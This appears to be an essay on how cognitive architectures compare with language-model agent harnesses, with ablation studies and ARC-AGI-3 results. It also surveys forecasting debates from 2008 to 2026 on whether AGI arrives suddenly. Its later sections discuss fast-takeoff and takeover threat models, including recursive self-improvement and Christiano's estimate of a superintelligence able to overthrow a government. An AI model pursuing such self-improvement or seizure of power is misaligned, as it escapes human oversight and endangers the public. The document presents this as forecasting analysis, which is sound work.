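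Burnell and his colleagues expect that a system with a serious weakness in one faculty will fail at *some* real tasks that most people can do. This is much milder than Goertzel and Wigmore's claim that a system with only eight of ten parts is dramatically impaired.

They also recommend testing the whole system, including its tools. They accept the odd consequence that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by using a calculator. By 2026 that software was making a large difference.

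### The old parts come back as a harness

A bare language model answers and stops. To carry out a long task, it needs a harness, which is software that gives it memory, tools and repeated turns. In 2023, Theodore Sumers, Shunyu Yao and two colleagues at Princeton saw that this software was coming to resemble existing cognitive architectures. Their paper, *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, begins with production rules, the oldest kind of which replace one string of symbols with another. A language model also turns one string into another, but it assigns probabilities to many possible continuations, and it learns those probabilities from data. Production rules needed an architecture to decide when to apply them and where to keep the results, so language models probably would too.

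They proposed describing every agent by its memories, its actions and its decision cycle, and took much of the scheme from Soar. In each cycle the agent proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out. Some actions affect the world, while others retrieve something from memory, reason about it or store a lesson for later. The correspondence is close:

| Soar | Language agent |
|---|---|
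| Working memory | Context window |
| Production rules | The model's parameters, plus written procedures that it loads when needed |
| Semantic memory | Files, databases and search |
| Episodic memory | A searchable log of past events |
| Decision procedure | A loop in which the model chooses an action and the harness runs it |

In 2023 Joon Sung Park and his colleagues filled a simulated town with 25 characters run by a language model, each of which kept a log of what it had seen. The software picked memories by how recent, important and relevant they were, which is similar to activation in ACT-R. When the researchers removed the characters' ability to reflect on their memories, and then their ability to plan, human judges found their behaviour less believable each time.

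Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a typical modern harness, for repairing software. It works like this:

1. The harness assembles the model's input from the task, the current plan and the history so far.
2. The model reasons about what to do and names an action, such as reading a file.
3. The harness runs the action and adds the result to the history.
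4. When the history fills 60 percent of the usable window, the harness replaces old results with short stubs and saves the originals, which the model can fetch back. At 85 percent, it has the model summarise the oldest events.

The loop then starts again. Unlike Soar's elaboration phase, it contains almost no knowledge about the task.

### Taking the parts out again

Harnesses have one big scientific advantage over the architectures of the 1990s, because researchers can switch off a component and rerun hundreds of tasks by the next day. Fan and his colleagues did this with four models. Three are Nvidia Nemotron models of different sizes, so readers can compare the effect of adding components with the effect of using a larger model. The table shows the percentage of 500 real software faults that each model repaired. The context window is 128,000 tokens except where the column heading gives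 32,000.

| Model | All parts | No plan | Command line only | All parts, 32,000 | No management of history, 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, 30 billion | 25.2 | 13.6 | 10.2 | 21.2 | 9.4 |
| Nemotron, 120 billion | 44.0 | 46.6 | 42.4 | 42.2 | 11.4 |
| Nemotron, 550 billion | 65.8 | 67.8 | 69.4 | 55.6 | 6.4 |
| Mistral, 128 billion | 68.6 | 69.0 | 45.4 | 63.8 | 12.6 |

The smallest model depends heavily on the planning component. Without it, 69 percent of its runs ended before it had changed any files, against 28 percent with it. For the two strongest models, the component makes no real difference to success and mostly saves money, because they have learned to plan without it. Within the Nemotron family, the special tools for reading and editing files also matter less for stronger models, and the largest version does slightly better with a plain command line. Mistral's model is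 an exception, losing 23 points on these repairs without the special tools but gaining nearly 7 without them on a different set of tasks.

Working memory became more valuable as the core model improved, while the planner became redundant. With a small context window and no management of the history, every model performs very poorly because its runs overflow the window and stop. Fixing this adds 12 points to the smallest Nemotron's score and 49 to the largest's.

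However, the ability to retrieve old results, the closest thing here to Soar's episodic memory, had no measurable benefit. Models never used it in 36 of the 64 settings that offered it, and average success was 0.36 points lower with it than with stubs alone. Perhaps rereading the file was just as easy.

On larger jobs, a more elaborate harness can help stronger models more than weaker ones. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, ran ten Chinese models with a minimal harness and with a full commercial-style one. On repairs of existing software, the advantage of the full harness mostly shrank as models improved. Public results for Anthropic's 2025 models had shown the same trend, with one elaborate harness adding 13.6 points to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5.5 to Claude 4 Sonnet. But when the job was to write a whole program from scratch, only the newest models gained consistently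 from the full harness, and weaker ones could not make use of it.

Hu and his colleagues then added five kinds of component to the minimal harness, separately and together. For the model Qwen3.7-Max, file tools added 4.6 points and specialist helper agents added 5.9, while compressing the history lowered the score by 4.9, probably because it discarded details the program needed later. All the components together raised the score by 7.4 points, from 42.9 to 50.3. This was more than any one of them added alone but less than the two largest gains combined, so completing the set produced no sudden jump.

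Other tasks depend on other parts. *Think Once, Act Fast* (November 2026) gave models a record of the current state, stored procedures and a world model that predicts what an action will do, then removed each in turn. Removing any one of them lowered success in all six test settings. In BabyAI, where an agent follows instructions in a grid of rooms, removing the world model cut success from 64.0 to 37.3 percent. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, the record of the state mattered most, and removing it lowered success by 16 to 18 points. These tasks seem to need different sets of parts, but an agent missing one part still succeeds fairly often.

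Making a harness more complex does not by itself improve results much. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey from June 2026, found that Claude Opus solved 76.8 percent of the same software faults with a minimal harness, 77.6 percent with a full-featured one and 73.2 percent with a third. The comparison mixes two versions of the model, so it can't show whether small differences come from the harnesses. Nearly all of this evidence concerns programming, the work developers have trained these models hardest to do.

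### GPT-6 Astra with and without its reasoning

The most striking case is Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results under two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

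| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures, 62.7 and 99.9, come from different effort settings. When the settings match, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and over 80 at low effort. Under the standard harness, the model has to work out the game again at every move, so extra thinking partly makes up for the reasoning it has lost. When the model keeps its reasoning, the effort setting hardly matters. The maximum-effort run cost about $17,000 with the adapter and $26,000 without it.

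OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the company trains its models with their earlier reasoning in view, and that ChatGPT works the same way. The standard harness removes that reasoning, so 62.7 percent is closer to the result of an ablation than to the score of a system still waiting for a missing module. An agent that lost its earlier reasoning after every move still got most of the available score, which is far from the threshold pattern. ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should manage even under those conditions.

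Memory was also not enough by itself. In July 2026 OpenAI made the same two changes for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, still below OpenAI's estimate of 48 percent for the average human tester. Neither company published separate figures for keeping the reasoning and condensing the conversation, so outsiders cannot tell which change helped more.

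The model itself improved even faster than its memory arrangements. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that, under the standard harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 percent and Astra 62.7 percent, all within 2026. Scores on this benchmark stayed near zero and then jumped, while broad indices rose a few points at a time. A game that requires many correct inferences in a row can produce such a jump even if each inference becomes only somewhat more reliable.

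Astra invented a shorthand for noting where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order. With the adapter, at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. In another test, where it could run its own code, it faced a maze with guards and patrols. It wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and one to predict the patrols, along with a script to check its predictions against the game. Astra wrote these specialised reasoners during the game, whereas Cycorp's programmers had written Cyc's by hand.

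### Soar and ACT-R with language models

The builders of the older architectures have mostly tried to use language models to supply the knowledge their systems always lacked. James Kirk, Robert Wray, Peter Lindes and John Laird connected a language model to a Soar agent that learns household tasks, a descendant of Rosie. Rosie relied on its instructor's explanations, but the new agent prompts the model for many possible descriptions of a goal, such as where a dirty plate belongs. It checks each description against what it can see, the words it knows and the actions it can perform, has the model repair the faulty ones, and picks the best. Without human supervision, the agent completed between 77 and 94 percent of its tasks after one attempt at learning them. It completed all of them when a person could approve or reject its suggestions.

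The division of labour is real because Soar does the checking, which language models of that time did badly. But the domain is small, a kitchen to tidy, and Soar's contribution would be easier to judge against a current model that checks its own suggestions.

Ganeriwala, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can translate programs between architectures. In *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models*, they asked ChatGPT to translate a simple counting program from ACT-R to Soar and back, six times in each direction. About 70 percent of the first drafts contained syntax errors, but the translations ran properly after people had corrected the instructions over two or three rounds. One difficulty was that Soar handles impasses automatically and ACT-R has no equivalent, so the translation must spell out every step. The study used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o,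 which were old by 2026, so the error rate is weak evidence of what is possible now. The need for expert help with such a simple program is more interesting, because the two architectures supposedly share a common model.

Rosenbloom has compared language models and cognitive architectures more systematically. His complaint about Centaur's unreadable numbers applies to all language models, but he grants that their architecture is tidier, since a few equations can describe it. The rules and facts in cognitive architectures are legible, partly because people wrote them, though he also sees hand-written content as a sign that an architecture's own learning is incomplete. Language models can answer far more questions, and he knows of no cognitive system that matches them without including one. But he finds their architecture incomplete because it can't learn on the job or reflect on its own reasoning,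 both of which Soar can do in some form.

The point about learning on the job is consistent with the zero for long-term storage in the Hendrycks table. The point about reflection is less accurate now. The network contains no component for reflection, but models have learned in training to catch and correct their own mistakes in the middle of a long chain of reasoning.

### Astra against the proposed tests

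AGI Society responded to claims that Astra was a general intelligence by collecting tests that researchers had proposed over the years and looking for results on each. The older tests include Turing's imitation game, the coffee test, the robot student and Nilsson's employment test. One of the newer tests is a list of ten very different tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who said that succeeding at eight would be strong evidence of generality.

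Astra's published scores were uneven. It scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 72.6 on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, 57.2 on Humanity's Last Exam and 41.4 on AutomationBench. Many of the proposed tests had no result. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which asks whether a machine can create something its designers cannot explain, the Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

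It also warned against adding up the achievements of different systems. OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, within days of the claims about Astra. An unreleased model had found the proof, and Astra formalised and checked it. Counts of the older architectures' abilities also combined achievements from different systems. However, a single copy of Astra produced most of the scores above without being rebuilt for each test.

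### Were the lists right, or unnecessary?

One reading of these six years is that the architecture builders had identified the right parts, but their projects stalled because the central component was too weak. They said a mind needs a working memory, long-term stores for facts, events and skills, and a cycle that chooses one action at a time. Engineers who had mostly never used Soar later built all of these around language models. Production rules could only do what somebody had written, and a good memory for events is not much use to an agent that understands few of them. The strongest evidence for this reading is the 49 points that the largest Nemotron model gained from managing the history, together with Astra's results.

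The rival interpretation is that training supplied most of the components and the lists of them mattered little, roughly as Sutton's argument would predict. Many architecture diagrams had a language module, but models acquired language by learning to predict text. Planning and reasoning followed with more training. Centaur predicted human choices across many experiments without ACT-R's mechanisms. Harness components that helped weaker models became a hindrance to stronger ones, and the facility for recalling old events went unused. A modern harness is mostly a loop, a command line and some way to avoid filling the context window.

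The ablations support this second reading for parts that process information, such as planners, and the first for parts that store it. A network can learn to plan during training, but if its parameters are then fixed, they can't store information about later events. Either something outside the network has to record those events, or the parameters have to change.

GPT-3 was broadly useful from the start with a learned core and none of the other parts, while architectures that had the other parts but no learned core produced agents that did what people had programmed, in Soar's case for forty years. The comparison is lopsided, since nobody gave Soar's learning mechanisms a comparable amount of data and computation. But it is unclear what Soar's chunking mechanism would have done with a trillion words, because it could learn only from problem solving that Soar could already do.

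The two readings lead to different work on long-term storage. Hendrycks and his colleagues suggest a memory module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters as it gains experience, which any architecture builder would recognise as a missing part. The alternative is to leave the design alone and train models to keep better notes. Astra's shorthand suggests how far that might go.

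## Would the last missing piece bring a jump? Forecasting arguments, 2008–2026

Forecasters who work from a list of missing pieces need to know whether competence will rise as each piece is added or stay low until the last one and then jump.

### Content or architecture

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argued about this question on the blog Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Dai and Crowley) also includes their in-person debate at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011 and a further post by Hanson from 2014. The debaters used "foom" to mean a machine going from unimpressive to far beyond human ability in a very short time.

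Yudkowsky thought that architecture, the basic design of a mind's thinking, mattered most. People and chimpanzees have similar brains, but only people have built cities and rockets, so he concluded that a modest improvement in design can bring an enormous gain in ability. He thought a machine with a good enough design could quickly learn what it needed and then improve its own design.

He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. Each neutron in the pile led to k new ones on average. While k was below 1, every chain of reactions died out. The fifty-seventh layer was much like the fifty-six below it, but it raised k to about 1.0006, and the reaction began to grow by itself.

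Hanson answered with the post "I Heart Cyc", which appears in the book of the debate by Yudkowsky, Hanson and colleagues. He agreed with Lenat's conclusion from EURISKO that machines learn slowly mainly because they have so little knowledge, and that researchers overrate architecture. If competence comes from a large stock of knowledge, no single insight matters very much, and many groups will add to the stock and copy from each other. Hanson therefore expected broad, gradual progress and doubted that one small team could leap ahead of everyone else.

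Cyc was a poor example for Hanson, since it accumulated 30 million hand-written rules and never learned to read. Language models fit his view better. They gained breadth in steps from an enormous stock of text, and several companies stayed close to each other. But the models could absorb the text only because researchers had found a method, described by a few equations, that turns text into knowledge without hand-written rules. That method is closer to what Yudkowsky meant by architecture. Hanson was right that a mind needs a great deal of content, but he underrated how much depends on how the mind acquires it.

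Fermi's reactor also shows that a threshold can be predicted. Below the threshold, one neutron sets off a chain of 1/(1 − k) neutrons on average, counting the first. That is 10 neutrons when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Fermi measured the activity as workers added layers and predicted which layer would make the reaction self-sustaining. He could do this because he knew what to measure. Goertzel and Wigmore complained in 2011 that nobody knew the equivalent measure for minds.

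### The slightly worse version

Ten years after the debate, the AI researcher Paul Christiano took up Hanson's side with a new argument. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. It is usually easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than to work out how to build the thing itself.
2. If many groups are competing, and the slightly worse version is almost as good, one of them will build that version first.
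3. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would already transform the economy and the balance of military power.
4. The world will therefore have changed radically before the incredibly intelligent one appears.

Paul Christiano forecast that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gave about a one in three chance to a fast takeoff, the kind of sudden arrival Yudkowsky expected.

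Christiano also considered the missing-piece view, in which a system has plenty of raw power but some crippling limitation, until somebody finds the last insight and all the power becomes usable at once. He knew of no really good historical example. Important insights had usually appeared long before anyone needed them, or in a weak form that people improved over many years.

His argument depends on the slightly worse version being almost as good. Under the first section's product rule, leaving out one part of ten removes more than two thirds of a system's competence, which is not a slight loss. But builders can also make a worse version by leaving every part a little crude, and a team that improves all the parts together passes through intermediate levels of competence. Under the product rule, competence jumps only if some part is all-or-nothing or the builders finish the parts one at a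 time.

Developers of language models took the first route, more or less by accident. GPT-3 could do a little arithmetic, translation and reasoning, its successors did all three better, and companies sold each version along the way. Soar and Cyc also worked early on, but only where people had written the knowledge, so nobody could have sold either as a slightly worse general intelligence.

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through the essay passage by passage, and he and Christiano then argued about it in writing. Christiano said they disagreed mainly about the period before anyone builds a superintelligent machine. He expected weaker systems to have changed the world by then, while Yudkowsky expected the world to look fairly normal until late.

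### Reasons to think intelligence is a special case

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) reviews the arguments for a jump. The research group measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same gain. Chess programs made a jump of a little over five years in 2007. Jumps of more than ten years are rare. The group had verified about five, and its examples include nuclear weapons, high-temperature superconductors and rocket cars. Without specific evidence about general intelligence, a large jump therefore seems unlikely.

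The difference between apes and people is the most natural reason to make an exception. AI Impacts and Christiano both replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or engineering, so their failure to do any is weak evidence about what a brain of that size could do if it had been selected for those abilities. AI developers, by contrast, have been trying to make their systems useful all along.

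Another argument for a jump is that a partly finished general intelligence may be useless, as half a word processor is. Goertzel and Wigmore's remark about two thirds of a human brain is similar. AI Impacts doubted the argument because people usually have several ways of pursuing any important goal. A machine that suddenly excelled at something important would also cause a jump in some broader measure that people already track, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, and such jumps are rare. The group added that if an ideal general intelligence would be far cleverer than a person, people are a working example of a lesser one.

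The argument from uneven skills is that a machine can replace a worker only when it has a minimum level of every skill the job requires. By the time its weakest skill reaches that level, the others may be far higher, so the first complete replacement could be much better than a person in many ways. AI Impacts answered that people can use the machine's strong skills before the weak ones catch up, as drivers use computer navigation in cars they steer themselves. This doesn't work for every skill, since a human driver can't use a computer's speed. The answer has held up well. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage and full marks for mathematics on Hendrycks's scale, and people used it for mathematics despite the missing memory.

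Progress might also be smooth technically but sudden in value, as when slightly better boats can reach the next island. AI Impacts replied with the example of an imaginary gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so the buyer would get a much better gun at a much higher price, and value for money would hardly jump. This assumes that manufacturers know where the threshold is and how to reach it. Lenat believed in such a threshold, but Cyc passed every point where he had estimated it would be, and no jump followed.

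The group was unconvinced by every argument it examined but called the question open.

### One undiscovered algorithm

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies the brain, expects a sudden breakthrough in AI, though he concedes that such breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could make a lot of money. He thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack and nobody has found. His evidence that it exists is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which consists of about 100 million repeating units of similar structure. He regards the cortex as one learning algorithm that starts out nearly blank. Its design has to fit in the genome, yet people invented farming, computers and rockets without any change to that design.

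Byrnes guesses that a machine using this algorithm could train from scratch to human level on something like one gaming graphics card. Once the method does anything that looks like a step towards general intelligence, he expects it to need 0 to 30 more person-years of work to reach superintelligence, meaning a system that reasons far better and faster than people in essentially every field. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years allowed for the same transition in *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast published in 2025. He expects the transition to take at most two years, and perhaps no time at all if a single training run passes both points.

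Byrnes attributes the long unproductive stage to how such a system would learn. Language models imitate human text, which makes them useful quickly but, he thinks, limits them to roughly what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Once a program like that reaches the level of a skilled human, which takes a lot of work, it needs very little more to go far beyond. Byrnes expects that any obstacle that could keep a brain-like system from superintelligence would already have kept it from using language or doing useful intellectual work.

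Christiano would object that a machine's advantages, such as size, speed and easy copying, could make up for its defects before the algorithm was complete, making the rise gradual. Byrnes replies that a gradual rise needs a bottleneck that lets the system do impressive things but keeps it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he cannot think of one.

Two older projects each had something like a simple core. Newell's group called chunking *the* general learning mechanism, and Wang built NARS on a single logic. Both systems were useful on a small scale, but people still had to prepare each new subject for them, year after year. Byrnes could say that these were the wrong algorithms, but both teams had good reasons to think their mechanism was general. The projects are still examples of a slow bottleneck in a design with a simple core.

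His position is also hard to test in advance, because it predicts that the right method will look unimpressive until shortly before it succeeds. His remarks about language models are easier to check. He expected them to remain research aids, on par with a programming library, and to help find the new algorithm only in that role. An unreleased OpenAI model has since found a proof that solves the Navier–Stokes problem, which counts against his low opinion of them. If a simple core exists, language models now look more likely to find it than he thought.

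### LeCun's six modules

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, also thinks language models are the wrong route to human-level AI, but his alternative looks much more like a classical architecture. His 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes six modules. A perception module estimates the state of the world, and a world model predicts how that state will change. A cost module rates how undesirable each predicted state is. An actor proposes actions, a short-term memory keeps track of states and their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other five modules to the task at hand.

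To act deliberately, the system tries out a sequence of actions in its world model, adds up the predicted costs, changes the sequence to reduce them, carries out the first action and plans again. With practice, a separate network learns to produce the chosen action directly. In outline, this is Soar's look-ahead search followed by chunking. But LeCun's modules would learn their contents from data such as video, and people wrote Soar's problem spaces by hand.

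An incomplete version of the design is already useful for one family of tasks. In 2025 researchers at Meta, where LeCun was then chief AI scientist, trained a world model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. With a simple planner, it let a robot arm pick up and place unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar settings in 65 to 80 percent of attempts. Breadth would depend most on the configurator module, and LeCun left open how it could learn to break a task into subgoals, a gap similar to one Soar had in 1987.

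One of LeCun's arguments against language models looks weaker now than when he made it. He reasoned that if each token has a small chance e of taking an answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is one in a thousand and the answer has 10,000 tokens, that probability is about 0.005 percent. The formula assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, but current models often notice their mistakes and correct them. LeCun still favors a different route, and he left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds world models.

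### What the builders forecast

The older projects' own forecasts are a reason for caution about any list drawn up by the people who mean to complete it.

| Project | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc, about 1990 | Learning by reading from about 1995 | It never learned to read by itself |
| Soar, 1991 | Gradual approach to general intelligence | New memories and learning, but people still write most of the knowledge |
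| BICA, mid-2000s | Major strides in five to ten years from joining existing brain models | DARPA ended the programme after the design phase |
| NARS, 2006 | More intelligence with each layer of logic | Tests did not compare versions with more and fewer layers |
| OpenCog, 2006 | A singularity in ten years, with enough effort | No human-level machine by 2016 |

Cyc's and OpenCog's builders gave dates and missed them. Soar's builders have the best record, partly because their promise was vague. Nobody ran the experiments that would have tested the BICA and NARS forecasts.

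### How much a stall should change the odds

A small calculation with assumed numbers shows what a forecaster can learn when a design goes decades without showing much breadth. Suppose that, before seeing any results, she gives the design a 0.4 chance of being right, split equally between the threshold pattern and graded competence. She then estimates how likely such a stall would be in each case.

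| Possibility | Weight before | Chance of a long stall | Product | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right design, threshold | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Right design, graded | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Wrong design | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.73 |

The products add up to 0.74, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The stall nearly rules out the graded possibility. It was equally likely under a threshold and a wrong design, so a wrong design remains three times as likely as a threshold. More decades of stalling would only push the weights towards 0.25 for a threshold and 0.75 for a wrong design.

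Suppose the team instead runs a more sensitive experiment, adding one part and testing whether the system improves, even slightly, on a wide range of unfamiliar tasks. She might expect an improvement with probability 0.7 if the design is right and has a threshold, 0.9 if it is right and its gains are graded, and 0.2 if it is wrong. A positive result would raise her probability for the threshold case from 0.24 to 0.50, and a negative one would lower it to 0.11. One such test would move her estimate more than all the years of stalling did, but the classical projects ran very few of them.

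The numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends mostly on the two 0.9s being equal. If even a threshold design would show a few early signs of breadth, the first 0.9 is too high. At 0.7, the probability of the threshold possibility stays at 0.2 instead of rising. Repeating the update for each of the five projects would wrongly treat their stalls as independent, since people had to hand-code knowledge in nearly all of them. The three possibilities also leave out a case that language models have made plausible, in which the memories and the control cycle were roughly right but the component in the middle was too weak.

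### The wrong reference class

A forecaster in 2019 could have ignored theory and counted successes. A standard rule estimates the chance that the next attempt succeeds as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of past successes and n the number of attempts. None of the five best-known projects had reached general competence, which gives 1/7, or 14 percent. Counting all 84 architectures in Kotseruba and Tsotsos's survey as failed attempts gives about 1 percent. Either estimate would have left the forecaster badly prepared for GPT-3, which was not a general intelligence but in 2020 could do more kinds of task than any of these architectures.

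She would have grouped the projects by what they aimed at, but how knowledge got into them mattered more. In the same year, before GPT-3 existed, Sutton grouped systems by whether they could turn more computation into more ability, which was a better guide to what followed. His grouping still did not make the outcome obvious, because many systems that learned from data were also narrow in 2019, including DeepMind's Atari program.

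The same error is possible in the other direction. Language models have improved fairly steadily since 2020, but a method that learns differently might not improve steadily. Byrnes's warning is useful here even to readers who reject his numbers.

### Using a list of missing pieces

Some forecasters list the steps to AGI and multiply their probabilities. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this for AI that can perform nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They used ten probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. They gave 60 percent to the invention of the necessary algorithms, 40 percent to a way for machines to learn faster than people, 16 percent to low enough running costs and 60 percent to cheap, good robots. The other factors covered chip production and disruptions such as war or regulation. Multiplying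 all ten gave a 0.4 percent probability of such AI by 2043.

With ten factors, moderate errors in each produce a large error in the product. The typical factor in this estimate is about 0.58. If it were 0.8, the product would be 11 percent, and at 0.9 it would be 35 percent. The method also requires every item to be necessary, but items on such lists often have substitutes, as the language and planning modules of the older architectures did. Before counting a piece as a barrier, a forecaster should find out how the best current systems manage without it and how fast the workaround is improving.

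In mathematics, a missing ability blocked less progress than people expected. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast on AI, discusses the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that there is very little evidence that AI systems can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that they solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. By his account, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, could barely solve any high-school competition problems in 2024, and won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025.

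Partial results deserve the most weight when outsiders chose the tasks and nobody rebuilt the system between tasks. A single impressive performance, such as TacAir-Soar's 48 hours of simulated flight, deserves much less. Weak partial results should count heavily against a project whose builders expect steady gains. If the builders instead expect a jump at some threshold, they should have to name a quantity that will rise before it, as Fermi could with neutron counts before his reactor went critical. Otherwise, only their theory supports the forecast.

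These rules have limits. No list is known to be complete, so a system may stall because it lacks something nobody listed. Workarounds can also pass every existing test and still fail in a job that lasts for months.

### What the forecasts of late 2026 rest on

The most discussed recent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define their milestones by what a system can do rather than by a list of parts. A superhuman AI researcher is roughly one that a company would rather rely on by itself than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters expect this to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

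Their main evidence is a measurement in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team from METR, an independent evaluation organisation, spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of it.

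Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone has sped progress up by about 1.7 times, and then extrapolate several measured trends. The share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI carries out gives a superhuman researcher in late 2027, and staff estimates of how much faster AI makes them give mid-2028. AI Impacts had said in 2018 that it would take the argument from self-improvement more seriously if somebody measured the feedback and found that it implied very fast growth. METR's work starts to measure this feedback, though it covers one company and a short period.

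Forecasts from trends can also be wrong, but people can score them along the way. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable quantities was about 65 percent as fast as their scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to 75 percent. Their model then erred in the opposite direction. Three months before the November update, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4 percent chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November. Lenat's forecast of a critical mass could not be corrected in this way, because it predicted no measurable steps before that point.

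Forecasting from a trend still requires choosing an end point, and that choice can reintroduce the missing piece. The group's earlier method used the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what length corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any finite length does. Tadepalli (2026) objects to a later step in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, arguing that METR's evidence concerns only AI research and does not bear on whether an excellent AI researcher would soon lead to a system that beats experts in every other field. That may require data from those fields, which a faster AI laboratory could not produce by itself. If he is right, general competence could arrive much later even if the trend in AI research continues as forecast.

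Other forecasters weigh the same evidence differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, recalls having argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. He still thinks so, but he now expects superintelligence by 2030 because he thinks AI research consists largely of the well-defined problems that models already solve.

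In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano gives a one in three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nothing slows development. This is compatible with his 2018 claim that slightly worse systems come first, since he can point to several years of them. It fits less well with the economic forecast he attached to that claim. World output is nowhere near doubling in four years, so if such a superintelligence does appear within a year, it may count as a fast takeoff by his own measure.

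The widest disagreement is between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and the researcher Ege Erdil, who debated in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo puts the chance of an explosive advance that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50 percent, and Erdil puts it at about 20 percent. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. For that year, Erdil predicts AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. His median date for full automation is 2040.
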